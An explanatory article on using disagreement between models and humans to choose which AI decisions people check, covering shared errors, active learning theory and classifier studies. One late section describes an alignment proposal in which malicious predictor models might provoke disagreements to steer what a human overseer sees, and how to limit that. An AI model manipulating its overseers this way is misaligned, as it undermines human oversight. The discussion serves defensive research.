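# Using disagreement between model and human to decide what people check

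## Why people check the cases where model and human disagree

When an organisation hands decisions to an AI model, people can check only a small share of them. One way to choose that share is a disagreement rule, which sends a case to a person when two answers to it differ. The answers may come from the model and a human, or from two models. Versions of the rule are used in breast screening, research on self-driving cars and the training of language models.

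TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review, according to the trade news site Social Media Today. People were involved in the other six million or so, which is roughly 1,600 for each of the company's 3,738 moderators in the region, not counting posts that moderators looked at and left up. Adding reviewers is only a partial solution, because they cost money, get tired, and apply different standards. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, lists how to choose which cases to prioritise among the field's open questions.

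### The four outcomes

When a model and a human each answer a case that has a correct answer, both may be right, only the human may be right, only the model may be right, or both may be wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of cases where only the human is right the "opportunity" and the share where only the model is right the "risk". The names make sense for a system that adopts the human's answer whenever the two differ, because it corrects the model's error when only the human is right and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one when only the model is right.

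When the model and the human are both wrong, their answers may still differ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same. On a question with four options they can differ, which makes the disagreement visible, but the checker has to find a third answer because neither of the two is right. A shared error is a case where both judges give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers will never reveal it.

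Shared errors are common, at least between language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picking. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 graduate-level science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15.

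### A worked example

Suppose a model and a human each answer 1,000 cases, with these results:

| Outcome | Cases | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | No |
| Only the human right | 70 | Yes |
| Only the model right | 50 | Yes |
| Shared error | 30 | No |

The model is wrong on 100 cases and the human on 80. The budget covers 120 checks, and for simplicity the checker always finds the correct answer. Checking the 120 cases where model and human disagree finds 70 of the model's 100 errors. Checking 120 random cases finds about 12, because the model errs on one case in ten. Checking disagreements therefore finds nearly six times as many of the model's errors for the same effort. It always misses the model's other 30 errors, because the human made the same ones.

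Much of the benefit depends on arbitration, the further judgement that settles each disagreement. An organisation that skipped it and always took the human's side would fix 70 of the model's decisions and spoil 50, leaving 920 correct answers, the same as the human alone. If arbitration settled every disagreement correctly, the total would be 970.

The two judges share 30 errors, but if their errors were independent, they would share only about 8 (10% of 8% of 1,000). On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases, the example scores about 0.27. Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between people and models on safety-related tasks, so the example, if anything, overstates how well the rule works. The results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) are less favorable to the rule. GPT-5-mini was wrong on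 about 31% of questions. People answered correctly, and so could have corrected the model, on less than a third of those (8.9% of all questions), compared with 70% in the example. These people were online recruits without special expertise, and experts might well have done better.

### Four ways to detect a disagreement

The example also hides a cost. Somebody had to produce 1,000 human answers before the 120 disagreements came to light.

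Sometimes the human answers already exist. A driver steers anyway, so a car's computer can continuously compare the driver's steering with what a model would have done, and the only extra human work is arbitrating the disagreements. In other settings, a team has to collect the human answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited people for 800 hours of rating to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Once a team has collected an answer for every sentence, it knows where people and the model differ, but a person has already read every sentence, so the disagreement rule can only reduce the number of second opinions.

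The most direct method is to compare two finished answers, and it works best when the human answers first. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may drift towards it, and if that answer is wrong, both make the same error and there is no disagreement to check. Shi and colleagues found that people who had a model's help corrected fewer of its errors than people working alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, treats recording a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation as a condition of effective review.

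**Predicting disagreement from past cases** avoids getting a new answer each time. The developer takes earlier cases that have both answers, looks for what the disagreements had in common, and sends people new cases of the same kind. The danger is predicting agreement where there is none. *Guarded Commits* (2026) tested ways of skipping human approval in a translation workflow. A cache of earlier results let the system skip about 17% of reviews. A second rule, based on automatic checks of glossary terms, segment length and structure, let it skip another 8%, but the human had disagreed with the machine on roughly 63% of those extra cases. A keyword search could classify only a minority of the disagreements among skipped cases. Most of those it classified were people smoothing clumsy wording or moving phrases, which the automatic checks did not cover.

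Disagreement within a group of models, called a committee, can stand in for disagreement between a model and a human, so no human answers are needed until the queue is ready. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) used two model configurations to build a queue for specialists, but warned that agreement "cannot close a case" because both models may have the same gap in their knowledge. The forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) support this warning. Errors correlated at 0.77 on average between three leading models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Shi and colleagues also found a higher correlation between two models (0.60) than between models and people, which is a reason to pay for human answers where the stakes justify it.

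A large group of models can help find errors even when its majority vote performs poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. So in nearly every case where the majority was wrong, at least one model disagreed, and a rule that flagged any disagreement would have caught the error. But the rule would also flag every question that a single weak model got wrong, leaving people with a long list to check.

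**Recording users' corrections** takes the least work for the operator. Users make these corrections when they edit a draft, take over from an agent or appeal against a decision. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But people correct only what they notice and object to. For example, someone who writes an abusive post has no reason to appeal when a platform wrongly leaves it up.

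A lack of interruptions is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the agent did well or that nobody was watching. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes Anthropic's study of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, in which new users interrupted the agent in roughly 5% of turns and experienced users in roughly 9%. The experienced users also let the agent run with less approval of individual steps, so their higher interruption rate probably reflects a change in how they supervise rather than worse work by the agent. Even among new users, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

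### Disagreement and low confidence

A simpler rule is to have people check the cases where a single model is unsure, which requires no second answer for comparison. Developers measure the model's confidence by asking it to rate its confidence as a number, looking at the probabilities it gives its own words, or sampling many answers and counting how often the most common one appears.

Having people check only selected cases can improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

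Using the model's confidence to choose what people check fails when the model gives wrong answers with high confidence. Ding drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. In 77% of the results, at least four in five answers were the same, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues found that on tasks about detecting deception, confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

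A second model can catch some of these confident errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one small open model answer a question and another read the answer. Their score rises as the second model assigns lower probabilities to the answer's words. It is 2 if every word gets a probability of one half, and 100 if every word gets one in a hundred. They measured how often a wrong answer scored higher than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice exam, this rate averaged 0.73 using the second model's score and 0.59 using the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of models, the average score was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right, while the first model's own uncertainty hardly changed.

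The advantage disappears when the errors are shared. With two models of almost equal accuracy on trivia questions, the reader's surprise fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. In the 1,000-case example, the disagreement rule misses all 30 shared errors, but a low-confidence rule might catch some of them if the model was unsure. The disagreement rule does catch the cases among the 70 on which the model was confidently wrong, which a low-confidence rule would miss.

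### Three uses of a check

What counts as a good selection of cases depends on what the checker's verdict is for.

If the purpose of checking is to correct decisions, the selected cases should include as many correctable errors as possible, and it doesn't matter how typical the cases are. Selecting cases where the model and human disagree suits this purpose well. In the example, 58% of these checks lead to a correction of the model, compared with 10% of checks on randomly selected cases.

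Using the checked cases for training requires more care, because each verdict becomes a label, an answer the model learns from. If a developer used the human's first answers as labels, without arbitration, 50 of the 120 labels would be wrong. Even correct labels would leave the problem of sampling bias, meaning that the cases people checked differ from the cases the system meets. The model was wrong on more than half of the checked cases but on a tenth of all cases, so a model trained only on the checked cases would learn from an unrepresentative sample. Active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which cases get labelled, has mathematical guarantees for some situations of this kind.

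The disagreement rule does worst at estimating the model's error rate. Dividing the 70 errors found by the 120 cases checked gives 58%, while dividing them by all 1,000 cases gives 7%. The true rate is 10%, which cannot be worked out from the 120 verdicts. A random sample of 120 would give the right figure on average, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

An estimate can be unbiased even when some cases are more likely to be selected than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily sample that favours risky and widely seen posts but still gives an unbiased estimate of how many views go to forbidden content. The standard method is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection, so a post with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten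 posts. If people check only disagreements, cases on which the judges agreed have no chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for this, so an unbiased estimate requires a random audit that includes agreed cases.

Platforms face the same gap. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user did, but conceded that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company therefore also estimates how much violating content people see. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes measuring wrongful removals by relabelling samples of content on which the company has acted. Two people may review an item, with a third to break a tie. The estimate comes from the sample, and disagreement between reviewers only determines which items get a third review.

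Frequent disagreement is not a reliable sign that an estimate needs more labels. A model that scores every essay one point too high always disagrees with people, but a handful of human scores is enough to measure and subtract the offset. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) assign more labels to tasks where human answers still vary after the best correction of the model's predictions. The ideal number of labels for a task is proportional to the square root of its importance times that remaining variance, divided by the cost of a label. Across 68 survey questions the remaining variance differed about tenfold, so at equal importance and cost the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest. The saving on that survey was modest, at most 4.5% fewer labels than an equal split for the same accuracy. The method also requires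 labelled cases drawn from the whole population under study, so it can't rely only on cases where model and human disagree.

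## Finding a cut-off on a line: what active learning theory guarantees

Suppose software scores every post on a platform between 0 and 1, and a moderator removes every post that scores above a fixed cut-off. The moderator never makes a mistake but cannot state the cut-off as a number. A developer who wants a model to make the same decisions has to find the cut-off by asking the moderator to label posts one at a time. No real platform faces a problem this simple, but it has an exact solution, and researchers use it as the standard example in active learning theory.

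If the scores are spread evenly over the range and the moderator labels 1,000 random posts, the highest-scoring post that stays up and the lowest-scoring post that comes down will be about 0.002 apart on average. The true cut-off lies between them, and a guess inside that gap mislabels about one post in a thousand. In general, reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε random labels.

The developer can use far fewer labels by choosing which posts the moderator checks. The developer collects the same 1,000 posts, sorts them by score, and asks about the middle one. If the moderator would remove it, the cut-off lies in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. The developer then repeats this on the remaining half. Each query halves the number of places where the cut-off can be, so ten queries are enough (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024). The number of labels needed falls from about 1/ε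 to about log₂(1/ε). Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that this search needs about 20 labels where random labelling needs a million. These figures exclude unlabelled posts, which cost a large platform almost nothing.

The saving depends on the shape of the rule. Suppose instead that the moderator removes only posts whose scores fall inside a narrow band containing one post in a thousand. Until a query hits the band, every answer is "keep", which rules out only the bands that contain the queried post. Finding the band can take around a thousand queries, about as many as with randomly chosen posts. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014), most of the rule families that interest theorists behave like the band in the worst case, so choosing the queries saves essentially no labels even when every label is correct.

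### Asking only where the remaining rules disagree

Sorting works for a single score, but posts described by a hundred features have no middle one. In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published a method that needs no ordering, now known by their initials as CAL. The developer first fixes a family of candidate rules, which the theory calls hypotheses. In the moderation example, each possible cut-off is one hypothesis. CAL then goes through the cases as they arrive:

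1. Keep every hypothesis that fits all the labels so far.
2. Take the next case and check whether any two of the remaining hypotheses answer it differently.
3. If they do, query the label and discard every hypothesis that got the case wrong.
4. If they all agree, record their common answer as the label and move on without asking.

Suppose the moderator has kept a post that scored 0.41 and removed one that scored 0.63. The cut-off could then be anywhere between those scores. A new post at 0.30 is below every possible cut-off, so CAL labels it "keep" without querying the moderator. A post at 0.50 is above some possible cut-offs and below others, so CAL queries the moderator. If the moderator removes it, the cut-off must be between 0.41 and 0.50.

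CAL can safely skip a case when all the remaining hypotheses agree on it, because the moderator's own cut-off is always one of them. The moderator never errs, so no label contradicts that cut-off and CAL never discards it. The answer the hypotheses agree on is therefore correct. The same argument works for any family of rules that contains a perfect one, provided the labels contain no mistakes.

CAL takes posts in the order they arrive, so it needs slightly more queries than the search that starts from the middle. The hundredth post triggers a query only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier post on the same side, and the probability of this is about 2 in 100. Summing these probabilities over 1,000 posts gives about 14 queries, compared with 10 for the search and 1,000 for labelling everything. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes this approach as the least one can expect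 of a reasonable active learning algorithm. CAL never requests a label that it could infer, but it does not select the most informative cases.

CAL can work without a list of every hypothesis, which would be impossible to write out for a large family. The developer can train a model twice on the labels so far, once with the new case marked "keep" and once with it marked "remove". If both attempts produce a rule that fits all the labels, a person has to label the case. If only one attempt does, the case gets the label used in that attempt. This shortcut fails for large neural networks because they can fit almost any set of labels. Both attempts would succeed on nearly every case, so people would have to label nearly all of them.

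Query by committee is the practical alternative, using a small sample of the remaining hypotheses instead of the full set and querying the cases on which the sample splits. Yoav Freund and colleagues analysed a version in 1997 that draws the sample at random. Unlike CAL, this version is more likely to query a case when the remaining hypotheses disagree about it more. If the cut-off could still be anywhere between 0.41 and 0.63, two randomly drawn cut-offs classify a post at 0.52 differently half the time, but a post at 0.42 only 9% of the time. CAL would query both posts, although an answer about the first usually rules out far more cut-offs. Freund and colleagues proved that the savings are exponential, as in the cut-off problem, whenever each query yields at least a fixed amount of information on average.

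With neural networks, developers usually form the committee by training several models on the same labels from different random starting points. The proof that skipping is safe no longer applies, because five networks may agree on a case where a sixth that fits the labels equally well would disagree. Real models also make the same errors more often than they would by chance.

### How fast the disputed region shrinks

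CAL saves labels only if the share of cases in dispute falls quickly as hypotheses drop out. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient, θ, which measures how quickly it falls. The distance between two hypotheses is the share of cases they answer differently. D(r) is the share of cases on which at least two of the hypotheses within distance r of the best one disagree. θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above zero.

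For cut-offs on a line, θ is 2. Cut-offs within 0.01 of the best one can lie on either side of it, so the points they classify differently form a strip 0.02 wide, twice the distance of 0.01.

A linear separator multiplies each of a case's d features by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive. If the cases spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, θ is at most about √d. With 100 features, hypotheses that each differ from the best one on only 1% of cases can between them differ from it on about 10% of cases. θ is much larger for the narrow band. If the band holds 1% of posts, θ is at least 100, because almost any other band of that size differs from the true one on only a small share of posts. Dasgupta notes that the hard part is finding the band. Once the search has roughly located it, the rest goes as fast as if θ were 4.

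The number of labels also depends on how flexible the family of hypotheses is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs and d for linear separators with d features, so d can stand for both the number of features and the VC dimension. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed to come within ε of the best hypothesis's error rate, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. The noise rate ν is the best hypothesis's error rate measured against the human labels.

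| | Labels chosen by disagreement | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | θ × d × log(1/ε) | d/ε |
| Noise rate ν | θ × d × (log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) | d/ε + dν/ε² |

### What human error costs

Without noise, halving the target error in the cut-off problem takes one more query. With noise, it can quadruple the number of queries because of the ν²/ε² term in the table.

To see why, suppose two rival cut-offs differ on one post in ten, and an inconsistent moderator agrees with the better one on only 55% of those posts. The error rates of the two cut-offs then differ by one percentage point. No single label can settle which is better, so the developer has to collect many labels on the disputed posts and count how many favor each cut-off. Picking the right cut-off 95% of the time takes about 270 labels. If the moderator agreed with the better cut-off only 52.5% of the time, it would take about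 four times as many.

More generally, let the disputed region hold a share p of all cases. If the overall error rates differ by ε, the labels in that region favour the better hypothesis by ε/p, and detecting a margin of that size takes about (p/ε)² labels. In the worst case, all the noise is in the disputed region and the labels there are close to coin flips, so p is about 2ν and the number of labels needed is of order (ν/ε)². Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) proved in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that every method of choosing which cases to label needs a number of this order on some data sets.

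Choosing which cases to label still helps. In a random sample, only one label in ten would come from the disputed strip, so the developer would need about 2,700 labels instead of 270. But the cases whose labels would help an algorithm most are often the ones that people label least consistently. An organisation that sends only borderline cases to its moderators should expect more mistakes in those labels than in the moderators' work as a whole.

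For years theorists did not know whether choosing which examples to label always helps in the agnostic setting, where they make no assumption about the noise. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) describes the older view that active learning cannot in general do significantly better than random labelling in this setting. The doubt came from the factor θ in the known guarantees. For a linear separator with 100 features, θ is about 10, so at a noise rate of 10% it cancels the tenfold saving.

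In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) removed that factor from the leading term, the part of the number of labels that dominates as ε becomes small. For every family of hypotheses, the leading term is now the number of labels that random labelling needs, multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. This restores the tenfold saving in the example with 100 features, up to a constant factor. However, the number of labels still grows with the square of 1/ε, and the saving is much smaller when the noise rate is, say, 30%. For a moderate target error, the remaining terms may also matter.

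*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) attributes the 2025 result to a strategy of separating cases into regions by how variable their labels are. An earlier method by Hanneke and Yang also estimated this variability, to avoid using too many queries on cases whose labels are nearly random. Disagreement between hypotheses doesn't by itself show whether one good label would settle a case or people will never agree on it.

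Another option is to leave such cases undecided. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, let the finished model abstain on uncertain cases with a controlled penalty, and obtained exponential savings in labels without assuming low noise. The algorithm no longer has to determine which side of a nearly even split is larger. In a moderation system, though, someone still has to decide the posts on which the model abstains.

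### A group of posts that nobody checks

Noise can do worse than raise the cost. In an example that Dasgupta and Daniel Hsu discussed in 2008, an algorithm settles on the wrong answer however many labels it can buy. The posts fall into four groups along the line of scores:

| Group, from lowest score to highest | Share of posts | What the moderator does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Keeps all |
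| Second | 5% | Removes all |
| Third | 5% | Keeps the lower half, removes the upper half |
| Fourth | 45% | Removes all |

No single cut-off fits all of these decisions. The best one lies just below the second group and is wrong only on the lower half of the third group, an error rate of 2.5%.

An algorithm might start with a few random labels, pick the most plausible cut-off, and then always query the post closest to it. The first labels will probably come from the two large groups, which puts the cut-off about halfway between them, inside the third group. Every later query also falls in that group, so the cut-off settles in the middle of it. The algorithm never queries the second group, where it wrongly keeps every post, so its error rate stays at 5%.

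CAL considers all the remaining cut-offs instead of one, but it can fail on the same data. If the first label from the middle of the line comes from the lower half of the third group, the moderator keeps that post, and CAL discards every cut-off below it, including the best one. All the remaining cut-offs would wrongly leave the second group up, so CAL records "keep" for each of those posts without querying any. If that first label comes from the second group instead, CAL finds the best cut-off. The second group is twice as large as the lower half of the third, so CAL goes wrong in one run out of three.

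Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni repaired the method by keeping every hypothesis whose error rate so far is within a margin of the lowest, and narrowing the margin as evidence accumulates. A single label that conflicts with the best cut-off can't remove it, so the second group stays in dispute until there are enough labels to judge it. When all the remaining hypotheses agree on a case, the algorithm records their answer without asking the moderator. That answer may differ from the moderator's, but the mistake changes every remaining hypothesis's error count by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

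The repair requires more labels, because the margins that theorists can prove safe are often much wider than necessary. Dasgupta tested the method with an ideal margin, which a developer could not calculate in practice. The task had ten features and a best possible error rate of 5%. The algorithm queried fewer than 70 of 500 cases, and after 50 queries it was as accurate as a model trained on about 500 labels. However, chosen labels were no better than random ones until the error rate had fallen to about 8%.

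In *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014) reduced the number of queries further by letting a predictor answer some of the disputed cases. The predictor's answers may differ from those of each remaining hypothesis on no more than a small, preset share of cases, and the algorithm queries only where the predictor abstains. The method still finds the best hypothesis in the end because this limit shrinks along with the target error.

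Labels for the cases where two models disagree show which model makes fewer errors, because both make the same errors everywhere else, but they don't show how many errors either makes in total. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that these totals matter when a developer wants the model that performs best on the group of people where its performance is worst.

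When models are judged by their worst group, labels for only the cases they disagree on can favor the wrong model. Suppose two models disagree on 50 of the 100 cases in each of two groups. On these disputed cases, model A makes 10 errors in the first group and 35 in the second, while model B makes 40 and 15. A looks better on these cases, with 35 errors in its worst group to B's 40. But if both models are also wrong on 25 of the agreed cases in the second group, A's total there rises to 60, while B has 40 errors in each group, so B is better. Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm therefore also requests some labels for agreed cases. It needs relatively few, because a single error estimate for the agreed cases applies to all the remaining hypotheses.

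### Weighting the cases that people check

Inverse-probability weights are a more general correction for sampling bias. For each case, the algorithm sets a probability p of asking a person for the label. A labelled case counts 1/p times and an unlabelled one counts zero times. On average, each case counts p × 1/p = 1 time, just as it would if people had labelled everything.

The same holds for errors. A case that a hypothesis gets wrong is labelled with probability p and then counts as 1/p errors, so it adds one error on average. To estimate the hypothesis's error rate, the developer adds up 1/p for every labelled case it got wrong and divides by the total number of cases, labelled or not. The estimate is right on average for any labelling probabilities above zero.

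The weights can correct the error count for shared errors in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where the model made 100 errors and the human made the same mistake on 30 of them. Suppose people check all 120 disagreements, and check each of the 880 agreed cases with a probability of one in ten. The roughly 88 extra checks find about three of the 30 shared errors. Each of these counts as ten, so adding them to the 70 errors found among the disagreements gives an estimate that averages 100, the true total.

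If people check each agreed case with a probability of only one in a hundred, the estimate is still right on average, but its variance is so high that it is almost never close to the true value. About three times in four, the extra checks find no shared error and the estimate is 70. Otherwise it is at least 170. A single case can contribute variance as high as 1/p, where p is the probability that people check it, so very small probabilities save labels but make the estimate too variable to use.

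Importance-weighted active learning builds these weights into training. Beygelzimer and colleagues set p for each case according to how far apart the remaining hypotheses are. If an answer can only be right or wrong, p is 1 where the hypotheses disagree and 0 where they agree, which is the disagreement rule. Setting p to 0 doesn't affect the ranking of the hypotheses, because they would all gain or lose equally on that case. If the hypotheses give graded scores, p can take any value between 0 and 1, and people see the most disputed cases most often.

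They also proved a guarantee for any other way of setting the probabilities. As long as p never falls below some minimum, the method eventually finds the best hypothesis in the family, for any data. It needs at most 2/p² times as many labels as random labelling, with p at its minimum. For a minimum of one in ten, that is 200 times as many, but in their experiments the method always needed substantially fewer labels than random labelling.

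A later algorithm keeps no list of surviving hypotheses. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) argued that one mishap, such as an approximation in the software, can remove the best hypothesis from such a list for good. For each new case, their algorithm finds the best hypothesis overall and the best one that gives the opposite answer. If the two have similar weighted error rates, the answer is in doubt and a person always labels the case. The larger the gap between the error rates, the lower the chance of a query, but it never reaches zero. In the example with four groups, the moderator would still occasionally see posts from the neglected second group, each with a large weight, until the evidence favoured the better cut-off.

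The weighted labels also remain useful after the first model is obsolete. A developer can reuse them to train a different kind of model because the selection probabilities are on record. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) stresses that the size of the bias is known exactly, since the algorithm created it. A pure disagreement rule leaves no such record for the cases it skipped.

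### When removing the bias makes a model worse

In practice developers often have a fixed pool of cases and pick from it without putting any back, which changes the chances at every pick. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the correct weights for this situation. If the pool holds N cases, the plan is to label M of them, and the m-th pick had probability q, its weight is

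1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

When cases are picked purely at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. A case with twice that chance of being picked gets a weight of about one half, if the pool is much larger than the sample. As M approaches N, the weights become more equal, because people label almost every case.

They then trained models with and without the weights. For linear regression, which fits a straight line, the weights clearly helped. Active learning had picked many unusual points, and without weights those points pulled the line away from where most of the data lay. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits, the weights made the results slightly worse, even though they removed the bias and did not add variance. In tests with pictures of clothing, a different network and a balanced set of digits, the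 weights made little difference or made the results slightly worse.

They explain this by two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new cases. Active learning selects unusually hard cases, which biases the training error upward. Removing only the second bias leaves the first uncorrected. A straight line has little capacity to overfit, so for linear regression nearly all the bias came from the selection, and removing it clearly helped.

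Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for simple models and for data in which some kinds of case are rare. When the purpose is to measure a finished model, training no longer interferes, and they expect the weights to help in most cases. They suggest occasionally picking a case completely at random, so that every case has some chance of selection, and otherwise following whatever selection rule the developer prefers. They also examined 15 widely cited papers on active learning with neural networks and found that only two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

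### Questions that no model could learn

The theory also assumes that a label teaches the model something. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that this often fails in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, such as what sport the people are playing. The study compared eight active learning methods across five models and four sets of questions. The methods included selecting low-confidence examples and a form of query by committee that runs one network many times with different parts switched off. None reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

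To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the questions and recorded its confidence in the correct answer throughout training. For 25–30% of the questions, this confidence started low and stayed low. They looked at 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable types. Some required reading text in the picture, which these models could not do. Others required several steps of reasoning, or outside knowledge such as what a symbol on a car stands for. Some had no single right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

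The active learning methods picked these questions first. A model that cannot read is uncertain about every question that involves reading, and it stays uncertain after a person supplies the answer, so the method keeps selecting similar questions. Random selection picked the unlearnable questions only in proportion to their number, and the rest of its picks were questions that helped.

Karamcheti and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the questions with the lowest combination of confidence and variability. When they removed half the pool, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth less still. The experiment identifies the cause but doesn't provide a fix, because finding the questions to remove required labels for the entire pool.

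A question the model cannot learn to answer is still worth sending to people when the aim is to correct decisions, because their answer fixes that decision. The answer is no use as training data until developers build a model that can learn from it.

### Choosing among predictors when some may be malicious

One proposal from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, uses the disagreement rule for safety. Suppose a developer has several models that predict how a human would answer a question. At least one is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which is which. The system asks the human the questions on which the predictors disagree and drops the predictors that answered wrongly. If the good predictor always matches the human, each question eliminates at least one bad predictor, so 100 predictors require at most 99 questions.

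One objection is that a malicious predictor could choose what the human sees. It could disagree on purpose about some strange question so that the system puts it to the human, and the question itself might be harmful or manipulative. The system can remove most of this power by taking questions only as they come up in ordinary use, because a malicious predictor could then wait for a convenient question but not invent one. If the predictors with good records disagree significantly about a question, the human answers it and the system scores every predictor against that answer. If they agree, the system gives their common answer.

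Waiting is risky because the predictors may disagree when there is no time to ask anyone. The refinement's author suggested looking ahead for questions likely to come up and cause disagreement, and settling them in advance. The search would have to be deliberately weak, without access to the predictors' inner workings, because a powerful search could find the kind of question a malicious predictor had prepared.

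Like CAL, the proposal assumes that a good predictor is among the candidates. If one is, then whenever all the candidates agree, their answer is the good predictor's answer. If none is, they can all agree on a wrong answer, and the system will give that answer without asking the human.

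## Two image classifiers: how many errors their disagreement reveals

An organisation that uses a committee of models doesn't have to collect human answers. The number of errors the committee reveals depends on how often its members make the same ones. Fridman, Ding and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured this in *Arguing Machines* (2017) with two networks that recognise what a photograph shows. They treated one, ResNet-50, as a finished product whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and used an older design, VGG-16, to check it.

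The test used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The networks' first choices differed on 11,645 of them, or 23.3%. Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would name the right category for each of these. ResNet-50's error rate would then fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of random images would lower it only to 19.3%. Combining the two networks' outputs without a person gave an error rate of 24.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the person.

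The published error rates are enough to work out how the two networks' errors overlap. For every 1,000 images:

| Outcome | Images | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | No |
| Only ResNet-50 right | 88 | Yes |
| Only VGG-16 right | 50 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 95 | Yes |
| Shared error | 107 | No |

The person corrects every disputed image, so the remaining 107 errors are all shared errors, about 14% of the 767 images on which the networks agree. The error rate for these two networks therefore cannot go below 10.7%, however carefully people settle the disputes, although Fridman and colleagues write that disagreement is enough to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy when people supervise it.

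On 95 of the 233 disputed images, the right answer is one of the 998 categories that neither network chose. A person who could only choose between the two networks' answers would leave an error rate of 20.2%, slightly higher than the rate after perfect checks on random images.

The large number of categories also helps the rule find errors. Both networks were wrong on 202 images in 1,000, compared with 73 if their errors had been independent, but on almost half of the 202 they chose different wrong categories, so their disagreement revealed the error. With the same overlap on yes-or-no questions, they would give the same wrong answer in all 202 cases, and disagreement would reveal only 50 of ResNet-50's 252 errors, or 20% instead of 58%.

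No person looked at any images in this experiment. Images that confuse two networks may well confuse people too, and some of ImageNet's own labels are wrong. If a person checking the disputed images got one in five wrong, the final error rate would be 15.4% instead of 10.7%. The rule would still leave fewer errors than perfect checks on random images if the person got fewer than about 37% of the disputed ones wrong.

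### Tesla Autopilot and a second steering network

The study's second experiment compared the first generation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, with a steering network the researchers trained. They had 420 hours of video from 16 Teslas, recorded while Autopilot was steering. Since most driving is straight ahead, they picked about 100,000 training frames with a balanced mix of steering angles. The network learned to predict the angle of the steering wheel from changes in the camera picture over the previous second.

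The second network learned from Autopilot's own angles, so it imitated Autopilot and had little chance of learning to recognise Autopilot's habitual errors. It could still disagree when Autopilot did something unusual or when the imitation failed.

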